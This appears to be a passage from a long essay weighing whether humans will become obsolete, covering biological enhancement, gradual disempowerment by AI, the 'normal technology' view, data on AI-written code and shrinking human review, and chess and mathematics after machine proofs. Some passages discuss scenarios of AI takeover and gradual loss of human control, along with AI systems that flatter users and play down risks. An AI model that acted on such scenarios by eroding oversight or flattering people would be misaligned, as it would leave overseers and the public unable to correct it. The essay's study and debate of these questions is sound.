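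Harari expects the gap to develop into biological castes. Kings wrongly imagined that they were abler than peasants, but an enhanced elite really would be abler. He argues that twentieth-century states, including dictatorships, paid for mass schooling and health care because they needed soldiers and workers. States would not have that reason to provide for people with no military or economic use. He is less worried about Sweden, with its welfare tradition, than about Bangladesh, so even on his account the outcome depends partly on institutions. Klincewicz and Frank would extend existing legal and economic protections to unenhanced people. Savulescu wants enhancements distributed fairly, possibly outside the market, but that would not help people who refuse them on principle.

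An essay in The Conversation expects some people to refuse enhancement even if it becomes as cheap and common as mobile phones. In the long run, it expects one or more posthuman species and a separate group of holdouts who call themselves the "real humans". It compares the holdouts to the Amish, whose traditional way of life the surrounding United States makes possible and protects. The essay suggests that if biological humans did die out, the most likely cause, apart from present-day threats, would be a lack of respect, tolerance and binding contracts between them and the posthumans.

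As long as a community of unaltered humans survived, Harari's prediction that *Homo sapiens* will disappear would be false, but humans could still have been superseded. Amish farmers are useful to their neighbours, but American government and science would run much as they do now without them. Unaltered humans might be in the same position even if there were hundreds of millions of them. But if nine people in ten refused enhancement, the altered tenth would probably still need them, unless machines did the work.

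The comparison with the Amish also overlooks that a young person who grows up Amish can leave and learn a trade elsewhere. If enhancement has to happen in the embryo, a child whose parents refuse it cannot choose it later as an adult. With devices that adults could add or replace, each generation could decide again.

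## The view that humans will lose influence without being overthrown

People could also become obsolete if AI systems become good and cheap enough to replace them in most jobs. People might then lose their influence over the economy and the state, even if the systems do what their owners ask. This could happen without a superior mind or enhanced human descendants. Kulveit and five colleagues called this process gradual disempowerment in January 2025. One of them, David Duvenaud, is a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who used to lead a team at the AI company Anthropic that tested models' alignment, meaning how well a system does what people want.

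### Why institutions have served people

Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons why economies and governments do a fair amount of what people want. People steer them on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Institutions also need people to run them, so even a ruler who ignores elections has to keep enough people fed, trained and willing to obey. This need may matter more than voting, but it is harder to notice because no society has ever been without it.

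In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at around 60 per cent of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70 per cent. Firms therefore sell mostly to people who earn their money by working for other firms. Governments depend on soldiers and police, who can stand aside during a coup or refuse to fire on a crowd. Ideas also depend on people to repeat them, so a creed that ruins its followers tends to die out.

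AI could remove the need in each case. Autonomous weapons would not refuse orders, and AI systems can already spread ideas. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed a moody, sometimes hostile character called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could then bring out a similar character in other companies' models. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because models reproduce it easily.

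As in Vinge's argument, competition gives institutions a reason to stop depending on people. A firm that has people check every decision will be slower than one that does not. Firms may also stop training people for work they expect to automate. Human skill could then start to decline before the machine works, unlike in Danaher's example, where human computers had no successors because digital computers had already outperformed them.

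### From lost wages to state policy

A loss of human influence in one domain could weaken the means of correcting a loss in another. For example, job losses could affect government through taxes. When firms replace workers with AI, income that used to go to wages goes to the owners of the machines. The government then collects less tax from workers and more from AI profits.

That changes what the government gains from spending on people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a school programme costs $10 billion and raises its pupils' lifetime earnings by $40 billion. At a tax rate of 30 per cent, the treasury gets back $12 billion, so the programme pays for itself. If AI does most of the work and the same schooling raises earnings by only $10 billion, the treasury gets back $3 billion, a loss of $7 billion. Voters may still want the programme, but the treasury no longer has a financial reason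 to support it.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that state support for people who have lost their wages would restore their incomes but give the government more leverage over them. Citizens would depend on state payments, while the state would depend less on their taxes and therefore on their cooperation. By then strikes would have lost their force, and AI companies would have more money to spend on lobbying. Police forces equipped with AI might also predict protests and stop them early.

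The closest existing examples are rentier states, which are funded by oil or similar revenue and can give their citizens less attention. By contrast, the authoritarian governments of South Korea and Taiwan needed educated workers and invested in schooling, and both countries became democracies about two generations later. These cases support only a tendency. Norway has large oil revenues and is still a democracy, perhaps because it was one before it found the oil. Many rich countries would be in Norway's position if AI profits replaced wages, because they are already democracies.

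### Citizens as a cost to the state

In an August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, Duvenaud argued that Western states have treated people well for the last 200 or 300 years because those states needed them: "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." He extends Harari's point about schooling and health care to political freedom, since he thinks countries with free citizens also competed better. In Wiblin's summary, citizens become a liability once machines do the producing and the fighting.

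Activism would be people's remaining source of influence. Duvenaud thinks democracies can tolerate blocked roads today because most people have jobs to go to. He expects that if 30 or 40 per cent of people had a huge amount of free time, letting them all protest as effectively as people can now would cause the state to collapse, so governments would crack down. Governments would also lose a reason to let people move about freely, since the economy would no longer depend on them getting to work.

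He also expects people to have less reason to defend one another's freedoms. If everyone lives on state payments from a fixed budget, a group that campaigns successfully for more leaves less for the rest. He concedes that the budget need not be fixed, because people might win a larger share of the machines' output for everyone.

The prediction about protest is doubtful. By Danaher's figures, a similar share of working-age adults in most of Western Europe is already outside the labour force, and those states have not collapsed. Many of these people are studying, ill or caring for someone, so they have less free time than Duvenaud's redundant workers would. Pensioners are a stronger counterexample. They do little paid work and cost governments a great deal, yet politicians are wary of cutting pensions because pensioners vote. But they may be safer than redundant workers would be, because younger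 voters expect to be pensioners one day.

Duvenaud expects a long and comfortable period first, in which almost everything gets cheaper. The competition for resources that Moravec described would begin only once the machine economy had doubled often enough to make land or energy scarce. The date therefore depends heavily on the growth rate. At 3 per cent a year, an economy doubles three or four times by 2106. At 30 per cent, it would double about 30 times, a billionfold increase, so it would almost certainly reach some physical limit before then.

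His own estimate is a 70 to 80 per cent chance of "doom" by 2100, meaning the destruction of much of what humanity values. That figure includes risks other than gradual disempowerment. He thinks the most likely future is that people gradually lose some of their influence and then lose control of misaligned AI, or that a faster takeover happens. In 2024 Andrew Critch, an AI researcher whom Kulveit and colleagues quote, gave a 50 per cent chance, on top of other risks from AI, that humanity would gradually cede control in a way that ended in extinction. He put most of that chance between 2030 and 2040.

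### Decisions people are handing over

If this view is right, people should be giving up decisions one at a time, each for a good reason. This fits a pilot in Utah, where an AI system from the company Nolla Health has been able to prescribe acne treatments since October 2026 to adults who have not visited a doctor. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), physicians check the system less at each stage. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before it goes out. For the next 500, the AI prescribes on its own and a physician reviews its decisions daily. After that, physicians review only a weekly sample.

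Nolla says that clinicians have agreed with more than 96 per cent of the system's recommendations. At that rate, they would disagree with fewer than 20 prescriptions in 500, but only after the prescriptions had been issued. Many patients would accept that risk for an acne cream, especially as the service starts at $4.99 a month (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*).

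The state has kept a good deal of control. The system can choose only from approved treatments that patients apply to the skin, and it does not treat severe acne. The pilot ends in October 2027, so Utah can take the decision back by not renewing the pilot. Sara Gerke, a law professor, questions whether federal law allows an AI to prescribe at all.

Hurricane forecasters use AI but still make the final decision. AFP (2026), in *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*, reported that the US National Hurricane Center ranks Google DeepMind's model among its best tools. The model predicted storms' paths very well in the 2025 season. If models beat the official forecasts year after year, it will be hard to justify letting people adjust the models' output.

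However, people in a hurricane's path don't lose influence by getting a better warning. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI chatbots, similarly argues that deferring to an AI is not disempowering in itself. The risk it describes is that teams of people and AI might outcompete people working alone while producing work that fits human values less well. That would be harder to detect than a bad forecast, because there is no observed outcome to check it against, as there is with a storm's path.

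Duvenaud expects AI to compete with people as friends as well as workers. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Are humans becoming obsolete?*, a summary of his *Guardian* article, includes his point that AI assistants already offer companionship at any hour. Kulveit and colleagues add that few people can get unlimited patience and affection from other humans, whereas developers can make AI that supplies both, and that a growing number of people describe AI models as close friends. However, people can have AI friends and keep their human ones, so the popularity of AI companions would not by itself show that they were replacing people.

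### Decisions people want to keep

Public statements mostly favour human control. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, China's account called for keeping AI "always under human control", *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reported. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, 2026) reported that no written statement from the talks included that agreement. Requiring human involvement is also a weak condition, because an officer with ten seconds to approve a list of targets would meet it.

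In October, Pope Leo XIV told AI scientists that giving AI systems legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility (Catholic World News, 2026, *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*). A legal person can also own property. If AI systems could own companies and keep the profits, people might lose their capital as well as their wages. Kulveit and colleagues also suggest restricting what AI can own, but they expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps, because the more money a rule costs people, the more they gain by evading it.

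Leaders of AI companies disagree publicly about how much authority people should hand to AI. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. She quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that people will want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI, though he has also said that people should stay in charge of many other decisions even if AI would make them better. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, rejected any "handover" of society, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

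Amodei replied that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, and that AI should remain subject to democratic processes. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also accused unnamed rivals of talking about human control while building much the same products.

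The distinction works for single decisions, but gradual disempowerment happens as people hand over tasks, such as drafting bills, screening benefit claims and deciding where to send police patrols. A government that handed over enough of these tasks would keep its formal authority without understanding what it was approving. Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that within 5, 10 or 20 years people will "have no idea what is happening anymore" in finance, politics or science.

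Duvenaud expects politicians to pass on more and more of what AI tells them, because those who use it will do their jobs better. Voters may object. When Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, acknowledged using ChatGPT in 2025, critics said they "didn't vote for ChatGPT" (The Washington Times, 2025). Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, thinks many people in the AI industry have accepted that machines will replace humans as the driving force in society. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that they accept this because it seems inevitable, not because they think it is good.

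### Whether owners and voters could stay in control

People might keep their influence if they own the machines that make the decisions. Tom Davidson, an AI researcher, argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that people would still have income if human wages disappeared. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If they do earn wages, competition from new copies could push those wages down to the cost of running the systems, or governments could tax those wages. Owners would not have to understand the economy, because AI could invest for them. They would also keep most of the spending power, and so a large influence on culture.

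Davidson accepts that this could leave most people with very little power. But it would leave a small group of owners, executives and officials with a great deal, and he sees no good reason why they would lose it if AI were well aligned. He guesses that a future in which all humans lose power despite aligned AI is a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. If ten thousand people controlled the AI systems, *Homo sapiens* would still be in charge, but billions of people would have no more say than if no human were in charge.

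Duvenaud doubts that owning the machine economy would be enough for people to keep their influence. Before the Industrial Revolution, the English aristocracy owned the land, had the political connections and knew many of the entrepreneurs, yet they mostly missed out on the new wealth. Kings once had absolute power and ended up as figureheads. Britain's tax authority is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, though the king doesn't decide what it collects or how the government spends the money. People might likewise own the machine economy in name without controlling it.

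Duvenaud admits that he cannot conclusively explain why people would not go on collecting a small rent forever. Kings also lost power less gradually than the comparison with them suggests. Parliament fought a civil war against Charles I and beheaded him, and James II fled after an invasion. Both lost to people who wanted power for themselves, which an aligned AI presumably would not.

Davidson also argues that aligned AI would help people notice the problem. The leaders of a few states and companies could ask a truthful AI where their policies were heading, then use it to negotiate a way out. Because humans would lose influence slowly, people could study the process and respond as it developed. He thinks refusing to hand over decisions could even be a grave mistake if AI had better judgement and good aims, and compares keeping humans in charge to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions.

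Knowing about the drift may not be enough to stop it. Kulveit and colleagues point out that if some countries give up the economic benefits of AI to protect their citizens' influence, the most powerful economies may be those whose citizens have the least. This could happen even if every AI system followed its instructions exactly. Davidson thinks coordination would be fairly easy because few states and companies lead in AI, but in his attempt to improve the argument he instead imagines about 20 leading AI companies and several rival blocs. In this scenario, most people prefer an AI that flatters them to one that warns them, and they dismiss studies showing that their systems play down future risks. The minority who still want the truth fall behind because they use AI less. Davidson found this version more convincing than he had expected.

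Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the original paper includes only feedback that makes the problem worse. Societies also organise against changes they dislike. In a 2026 Reuters/Ipsos survey, for example, 57 per cent of Americans opposed building a data centre in their community. Such opposition could delay or reverse the handover, and so could slow adoption by firms. Opposition could also turn into serious conflict, which Jedlička thinks might begin before advanced AI arrives, simply because people expect it. Duvenaud allows for conflict, but in his account it gives governments a reason to restrict people's freedoms.

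### What evidence would support each side

The amount of work AI does cannot settle whether humans will lose influence, because Davidson also expects AI to do almost everything. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) suggests a better test, counting people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to regain it. The most useful evidence is therefore what happens when people try to take back control of a decision from AI.

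Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of GDP and of major corporate decisions, as well as the complexity of new laws. High values would show only that people had delegated a lot to AI, but they would support the prediction of disempowerment if attempts to reverse the delegation also failed. For example, a party might win an election by promising to remove AI from policing and then find that the police could not work without it. Utah might discover a pattern of harmful prescriptions by its AI system but keep using it because too few doctors were left to replace it. The prediction would also gain support if long-established democracies spent less on schools and tolerated less protest as taxes on AI profits replaced taxes on wages.

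Davidson's view would gain support if wages fell to a much smaller share of income while voters still removed governments, raised taxes on AI companies and received the money. It would also gain support if a regulator withdrew an AI system that outperformed people, because the public disliked its other effects, and did not have to bring it back a few years later to keep up with a rival country. If only large shareholders and senior officials could still make such changes, Davidson would be right that some humans had kept control, and Duvenaud would be right that nearly everyone else had lost influence.

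## The view that humans will stay needed and in charge

Davidson and Duvenaud both expect AI to do nearly all the work, though they disagree about who would then hold power. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject that shared expectation. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, describes AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, and their *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) stresses that "normal" does not mean mundane. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, slowly enough for people to move into new kinds of work as AI takes over the old ones.

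### Capability, products and use

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between AI methods, applications and adoption, which people tend to conflate when they talk about "AI progress". Methods, such as large language models, determine what AI can do in principle. Applications are products that use those methods. Adoption happens when a person or firm decides to use a product. Methods can improve suddenly, but the economy changes only after companies build applications and customers reorganise their work around them. The argument would therefore hold no matter how much researchers sped up progress in methods.

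AI applications take time to develop because many of them have to learn from real use. The program AlphaZero could learn chess in a few hours by playing against itself because losing a simulated game does no harm. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop, since better cars can drive in more places and collect data that improves them further. But that loop took more than two decades because crashes do real harm. AI systems may also have to learn on the job, separately in each organisation, because much of what staff know isn't written down.

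Testing can also miss problems that appear in use. Epic, which sells software to hospitals, built a tool to predict sepsis. The tool looked accurate in Epic's tests but then missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its accuracy in testing came partly from doctors who had already spotted the infection.

Adoption can be slower still. Electric power barely showed in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station. Large gains came only when factory owners redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and managed workers. Generative AI looked similar in August 2024. Forty per cent of American adults used it, but so infrequently that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

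### Directing and supervising machines

Most jobs before the Industrial Revolution were manual. Factory workers now spend much of their time monitoring assembly lines, programming robots and dealing with breakdowns. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to cause a comparable change, with more and more of people's work being to tell AI systems what to do and check that they do it. Some existing tasks would also remain after the core of a job was automated. Truck drivers inspect their vehicles, secure loads, make repairs and deal with customers, all of which are harder to automate than driving on a motorway.

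People can supervise AI systems without approving every decision. Narayanan and Kapoor expect anyone who has to approve them all to start doing so without proper scrutiny, or to lose out to competitors who skip the step. They prefer regular audits, monitoring that alerts a person when something unusual happens, strict limits on what a system can access, and automatic shutdown when it crosses a danger threshold. Utah's prescribing pilot is moving towards this kind of supervision.

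Vinge thought competition would favour the more dangerous machine. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that unreliable AI is bad for business. They point to self-driving cars, where Waymo, the most cautious of the main companies, became the leader, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Regulation ended similar races to cut corners on safety in older industries such as steamboats and meatpacking. But those regulators had authority over all the competitors, which nobody has over rival states. The essay also excludes military AI, so it does not address the part of Kulveit and colleagues' argument that depends on governments no longer needing soldiers.

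### The restatement of November 2026

Parts of the 2025 essay are now out of date. It described AI's impact on real software engineering as apparently modest and treated the unreliability of agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) as a major barrier. By April 2026, about 90 per cent of the code changes at one software company were labelled as AI-written. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of results and found that both superforecasters and AI experts had expected slower progress than occurred.

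The newer version of this view allows for powerful AI. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and call AI transformative, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on how people and organisations change than on capability. They criticise both people who think superintelligence will remove every obstacle and people who treat existing professions and rules as fixed. In their example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years. They want to ask whether regulators could make trials faster, for instance by moving some of the testing onto computers.

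That proposal is meant to remove many of the bottlenecks that some people hope will keep humans necessary. If it succeeds, AI will spread faster than the argument behind it would otherwise imply.

Kapoor and colleagues also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, which Good thought would lead to an intelligence explosion. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose answers a computer can check and on open-ended ones. When they had leading agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. Unlike the argument about institutions, this is a claim about what AI can do, and better agents could overturn it. The researchers plan to repeat the test regularly. In a keynote that July, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said the normal-technology framework was correct "unless and until" there was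 a discontinuity, such as one caused by self-improving AI. He added that even then no achievement in a laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work.

### What happened to the extra code

Software is a good test of the claim about bottlenecks, because programmers adopted AI early and their tools record each stage of production. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people were using AI privately, and compared what each did next. The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone.

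| Stage of production | Output with AI, as a multiple of output without it |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180 per cent and releases by 30 per cent. The researchers also counted new apps in four online marketplaces and found more of them overall, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase.

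Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking effect with a model in which each stage combines AI's output with human effort. Their results fit an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that neither input can easily replace the other. If *A* is the AI's contribution, *H* is the human one, and the two have equal weights (invented here for illustration), output is (½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3). Starting with both at 1, doubling *A* raises output by 21 per cent, and even unlimited *A* would raise it by only 26 per cent.

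That ceiling exists because *H* stays at 1, and it would disappear if AI also took over the human stage. The researchers expect AI to relieve the human bottlenecks as it improves, according to MIT Sloan's summary of the study, *AI boosts worker productivity*.

This has already begun at one company. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software firm whose chief technology officer had told them in June 2025 to double their merged pull requests within a year. The average per developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of colleagues in the same months, and attributed a 1.46-fold increase to AI. AI's full effect could be as large as the total 2.09-fold rise, because they could not tell how much of the rest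 came from AI improvements that reached everyone at once.

The doubling is consistent with Demirer and colleagues, who found an even larger rise in pull requests. The changes in reviewing are harder to reconcile with the normal-technology view. Pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, and the company made up the shortfall mostly with AI reviewers. The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39 to 21 per cent. The share that an AI reviewed rose from 19 to 84 per cent. Even so, the share of changes that undid earlier ones did not rise, though this is only a rough measure of quality because it can miss defects and code that will be hard to maintain.

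Other results from the same company fit the view better. The gain was about 44 per cent in projects begun since 2022, but only 12 per cent in older ones, which is too small to distinguish from zero. He and colleagues also regard the company as close to a best case, because it encouraged AI use and did not limit spending on the tools.

Most firms seem to have adapted less. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used data from 718 firms that adopted AI at different times. Coding agents raised the amount of code by 30 per cent, but their effect on finished work was small and statistically insignificant. The researchers could rule out a gain above 12 per cent. Reviews took longer, and more of the code needed revision. The researchers found no significant change in employment and could rule out a fall of more than 2.9 per cent in firms' total staff.

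People are also looking at the code less closely, though a person still approves most changes. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations, most of them prominent AI developers. Human colleagues reviewed about 80 per cent of changes made without AI, and the rate for changes made with it was typically about 8 percentage points lower. By June 2026, reviewers were writing less than half as many comments per thousand lines as in early 2024, whether or not AI had helped write the code.

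### Adoption outside software

Evidence from other industries suggests that firms pay for AI some time before they profit from it. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 executives and found that AI adoption was widespread but limited at most firms, consisting mainly of subscriptions. Executives reported higher productivity, but revenue had apparently not yet risen to match. On balance, they expected AI to reduce employment slightly in the near term.

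McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied US manufacturers using Census Bureau data from 2017 and 2021, before most firms had generative AI. Firms that adopted industrial AI became less productive and less profitable at first but improved later, and older firms had the worst losses. This supports the claim that reorganising takes time and money. But the adopters also bought more industrial robots and cut jobs, so a firm that adapts slowly may still end up needing fewer people.

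### Whether people would be needed after AI had spread

A slow rollout would only delay obsolescence. If AI took 40 years to transform productivity, as electricity did, the transformation would finish in the mid-2060s, leaving time for another just as slow before 2106. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that progress will continue beyond the world they describe, and they write "We do not know" about what comes after it. Their case is therefore much stronger against a forecast of obsolescence by 2035 than against one for 2106, unless people have some lasting advantage, and Narayanan and Kapoor suggest several.

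One argument for this view is that people move to other work when machines take over a task. The task becomes cheap, and people turn to tasks that machines cannot yet do, including new ones. Narayanan and Kapoor think this could continue even if AI eventually did everything that people do today. It has happened with farming and manufacturing, but many of the displaced workers moved into jobs that needed human thought, and AI can now do that kind of work. For the pattern to continue, people would have to learn new tasks before machines did, or still be worth employing at tasks that machines do better, which is possible under the theory of comparative advantage.

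People would also have to say what they want. This reason for needing people could last longest, since it doesn't depend on machines being bad at anything. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that anyone who has outsourced software knows how much effort it takes to specify it. But much of that effort is working out details, which a capable AI could do by asking questions and showing drafts. A restaurant needs customers to choose dishes but does not employ them. Similarly, people might still be needed to set goals even if few of them had jobs, in which case they would be economically obsolete but still in charge.

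Narayanan and Kapoor also deny that AI can be more intelligent, in any useful sense, than people using AI. They concede that in chess a human partner adds almost nothing to the machine, but think few real tasks are like that. In forecasting elections, for example, they argue that chance limits everyone's accuracy and that trained people are already near the limit, so AI will not do meaningfully better. Even if they are right, AI could make people obsolete without being much better than they are, because employers would obviously prefer a machine that forecast as well as a person for a hundredth of the price.

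Their remaining reason is that AI without human control makes too many mistakes to be profitable. That holds only while human involvement reduces mistakes. Kapoor and colleagues describe self-driving cars as safer than human drivers and cite resistance to them as an obstacle to progress. Self-driving cars are also the 2025 essay's main example of slow learning from real use, which produced a car that doesn't need a driver.

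Staying in charge is a separate matter from staying employed, and Narayanan has made a large concession about it. In April 2025 he debated Ajeya Cotra, who studies how to prepare for very advanced AI, in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* They discussed a world in which human chief executives keep their titles but have to let AI make all the decisions because every competitor does. "I think we're definitely headed for that world," Narayanan said, though he expected it to take decades and was not sure that it was a safety risk. He compared it to the internet, which every company now needs to compete. But the internet doesn't choose a company's strategy. Executives who could not reject the AI's strategy without ruining the firm would have lost influence in the way that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

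Cotra also asked Narayanan what would change his mind. He said his views would change substantially if AI systems inside AI companies rose to the level of team leaders, handled procurement and moved large sums of money, which he would consider "really strong evidence". He would be similarly impressed if an AI learned, mostly in a laboratory, a real-world skill such as driving or drafting a legal complaint after talking to the client. Either result would suggest that AI could skip much of the slow learning inside organisations that his timetable depends on.

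## The view that humans cannot become obsolete in general

Narayanan and Kapoor's case depends on what machines can do, so it would fail if machines became capable enough. Danaher's argument would still hold. He expects people to become obsolete in many activities but doubts that they could become obsolete in general, because they do some things for reasons unrelated to who does them best.

He combines his two distinctions, between narrow and general obsolescence and between actual and perceived, and asks whether each combination is plausible and coherent:

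| | Actual | Perceived |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Plausible, and has happened | Plausible, and has happened |
| General | Uncertain | Plausible and coherent |

The obsolescence of human computers was actual and narrow. Obsolescence is narrow but only perceived when workers and employers wrongly think a skill has no use and stop developing it. Perceived general obsolescence resembles what happens to many old people in Western societies, whose families assume they have nothing left to contribute. Danaher's doubts are about actual general obsolescence, the form closest to the prediction about *Homo sapiens*.

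### Purposes and performances

A typewriter has one main purpose, and word processors made it obsolete by serving that purpose better. Danaher thinks that calling humans generally obsolete treats them as if they had a finite list of purposes, all of which machines could eventually serve better. People keep finding new activities and reasons to do them, and he sees no obvious limit to this.

By itself, this does little to support his view, because machines could be better than people at every item on an endless list. If people invented a new craft every week and machines outdid them at it by the following week, people would never run out of purposes, but they would be second best at every craft more than a week old.

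Danaher's argument therefore relies more on his distinction between activities that people value for their results and those they value for their own sake. A company pays an accountant to get correct accounts, and would accept them just as readily from a machine. Someone who plays chess for pleasure wants to play, so having a machine play for them would not help. Danaher says much the same of friendship and family life, which may have useful results but which people do not value mainly for that reason.

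Some goals also require a particular person. A father who wants a visit from his daughter cannot get it from anyone or anything else, however entertaining. But if he just wants company, a patient chatbot might be enough. How much of life the argument covers therefore depends on what people want, which could change.

Danaher considers actual general obsolescence uncertain rather than impossible, for three reasons. An individual can lose almost every capacity, as someone in a persistent vegetative state has, though such cases are rare and technology seldom causes them. Societies may also fail to adapt. People might in principle find new purposes, but a culture built around paid work could leave them without any accepted role, as what Marxists call a "surplus population". Finally, people can fall behind other people even in activities they enjoy for their own sake. Sparrow's example is someone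 who enjoys sudoku but knows that enhanced people solve the puzzles faster.

A society's failure to adapt matters most when a forecast covers a limited period, such as a human lifetime. If machines took over most work in twenty years but attitudes to work took sixty years to change, a generation or two could experience something very like general obsolescence, even if the idea is incoherent in theory.

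### Chess after the engines

In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, and no human can now compete with the best engines. Human tournaments are still popular, and Danaher points out that people work hard at the game and get a lot of satisfaction from it.

He says that humans are, strictly speaking, obsolete at chess, but also that the idea of obsolescence makes no sense for games. These claims seem to conflict, but both can be true if chess serves more than one goal. Someone who only wants to know the best move in a position doesn't need to ask a grandmaster, but an engine can't replace either player in a contest between two people.

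Chess is an unusually favourable case because organisers can ban engines from tournament games. The ban harms nobody, since people outside the game have no use for the moves. A delivery company that banned route-planning software, however, would lose customers to one that used it. Chess also provides a living for very few people, and most players earn their money elsewhere and spend some of it on chess.

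### Mathematics after the proofs of 2026

Mathematics is a harder test of this view than chess, because other people use the results. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that the company's models had proved the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, which extends Bernhard Riemann's 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Aaronson (2026) reported in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof has 17.4 million lines. The proof is written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

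The mathematician Christina Pagel (2026) writes in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* that no human has read it. Alpöge estimates that a version people could read would be more than 250,000 pages long, which would take nearly seven years at 100 pages a day. Pagel also used Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems to count how many famous problems were solved each year. She found about three a year between 2015 and 2025, none of them solved with AI, and 13 in 2026, all solved with AI.

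Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, had written about his own work two months earlier, after OpenAI's models solved a version of another famous problem, on the equations of fluid flow. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) said he expected that any theorem he proved from then on would be for enjoyment or edification, not because anyone needed him to prove it. In Danaher's terms, the only reason he had left to prove theorems was the one that did not depend on results.

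Mathematicians seem to want more than proofs. Pagel notes that almost nobody thought the Riemann hypothesis was false, since computers had checked the first 12 trillion relevant cases. She is excited that the proof may contain new links between branches of mathematics, but nobody knows where in it they are. *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) begins with the mathematician Bill Thurston's remark that the product of mathematics is "clarity and understanding", not theorems by themselves.

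The 2027 rules of the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, reflect a similar view. Authors may use AI, but every listed author must be human, and they must submit a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which at least one of them appears and explains the work. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* let AI help with the slides but not give the talk, and allow reviewers to reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits. These rules suggest that the organisers want authors to understand their theorems as well as prove them.

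But the organisers had other motives too. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* lists the fear of a flood of submissions, many of them mediocre, and the effort of making a video may deter some of them. Reviewers still judge mainly the paper and do not have to watch the video. The organisers also worried about speakers who could not answer basic questions about their own papers. That is a reason to want authors who understand their work, but only as long as people go to conferences to learn from one another.

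People are still submitting papers. STOC received 1,665 for 2027, about twice as many as in each of the two previous years. Since AI makes papers much easier to produce, the increase is weak evidence of how much of the thinking people still do.

Some arguments for keeping human mathematicians depend on the results they produce, and better machines could defeat those arguments. When OpenAI released 372 mathematical papers in October, Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, wrote that mathematicians who understood the new ideas would find uses for them, including practical ones. He saw this as a reason to keep human understanding central, unless people were happy to leave the understanding to AI as well. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, similarly expect that people will be needed to choose the questions, but admit that AI may eventually do that better too. Their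 claim that mathematics has an "irreducibly human" role as part of human culture is safer, because an AI could understand a theorem perfectly without any person understanding it.

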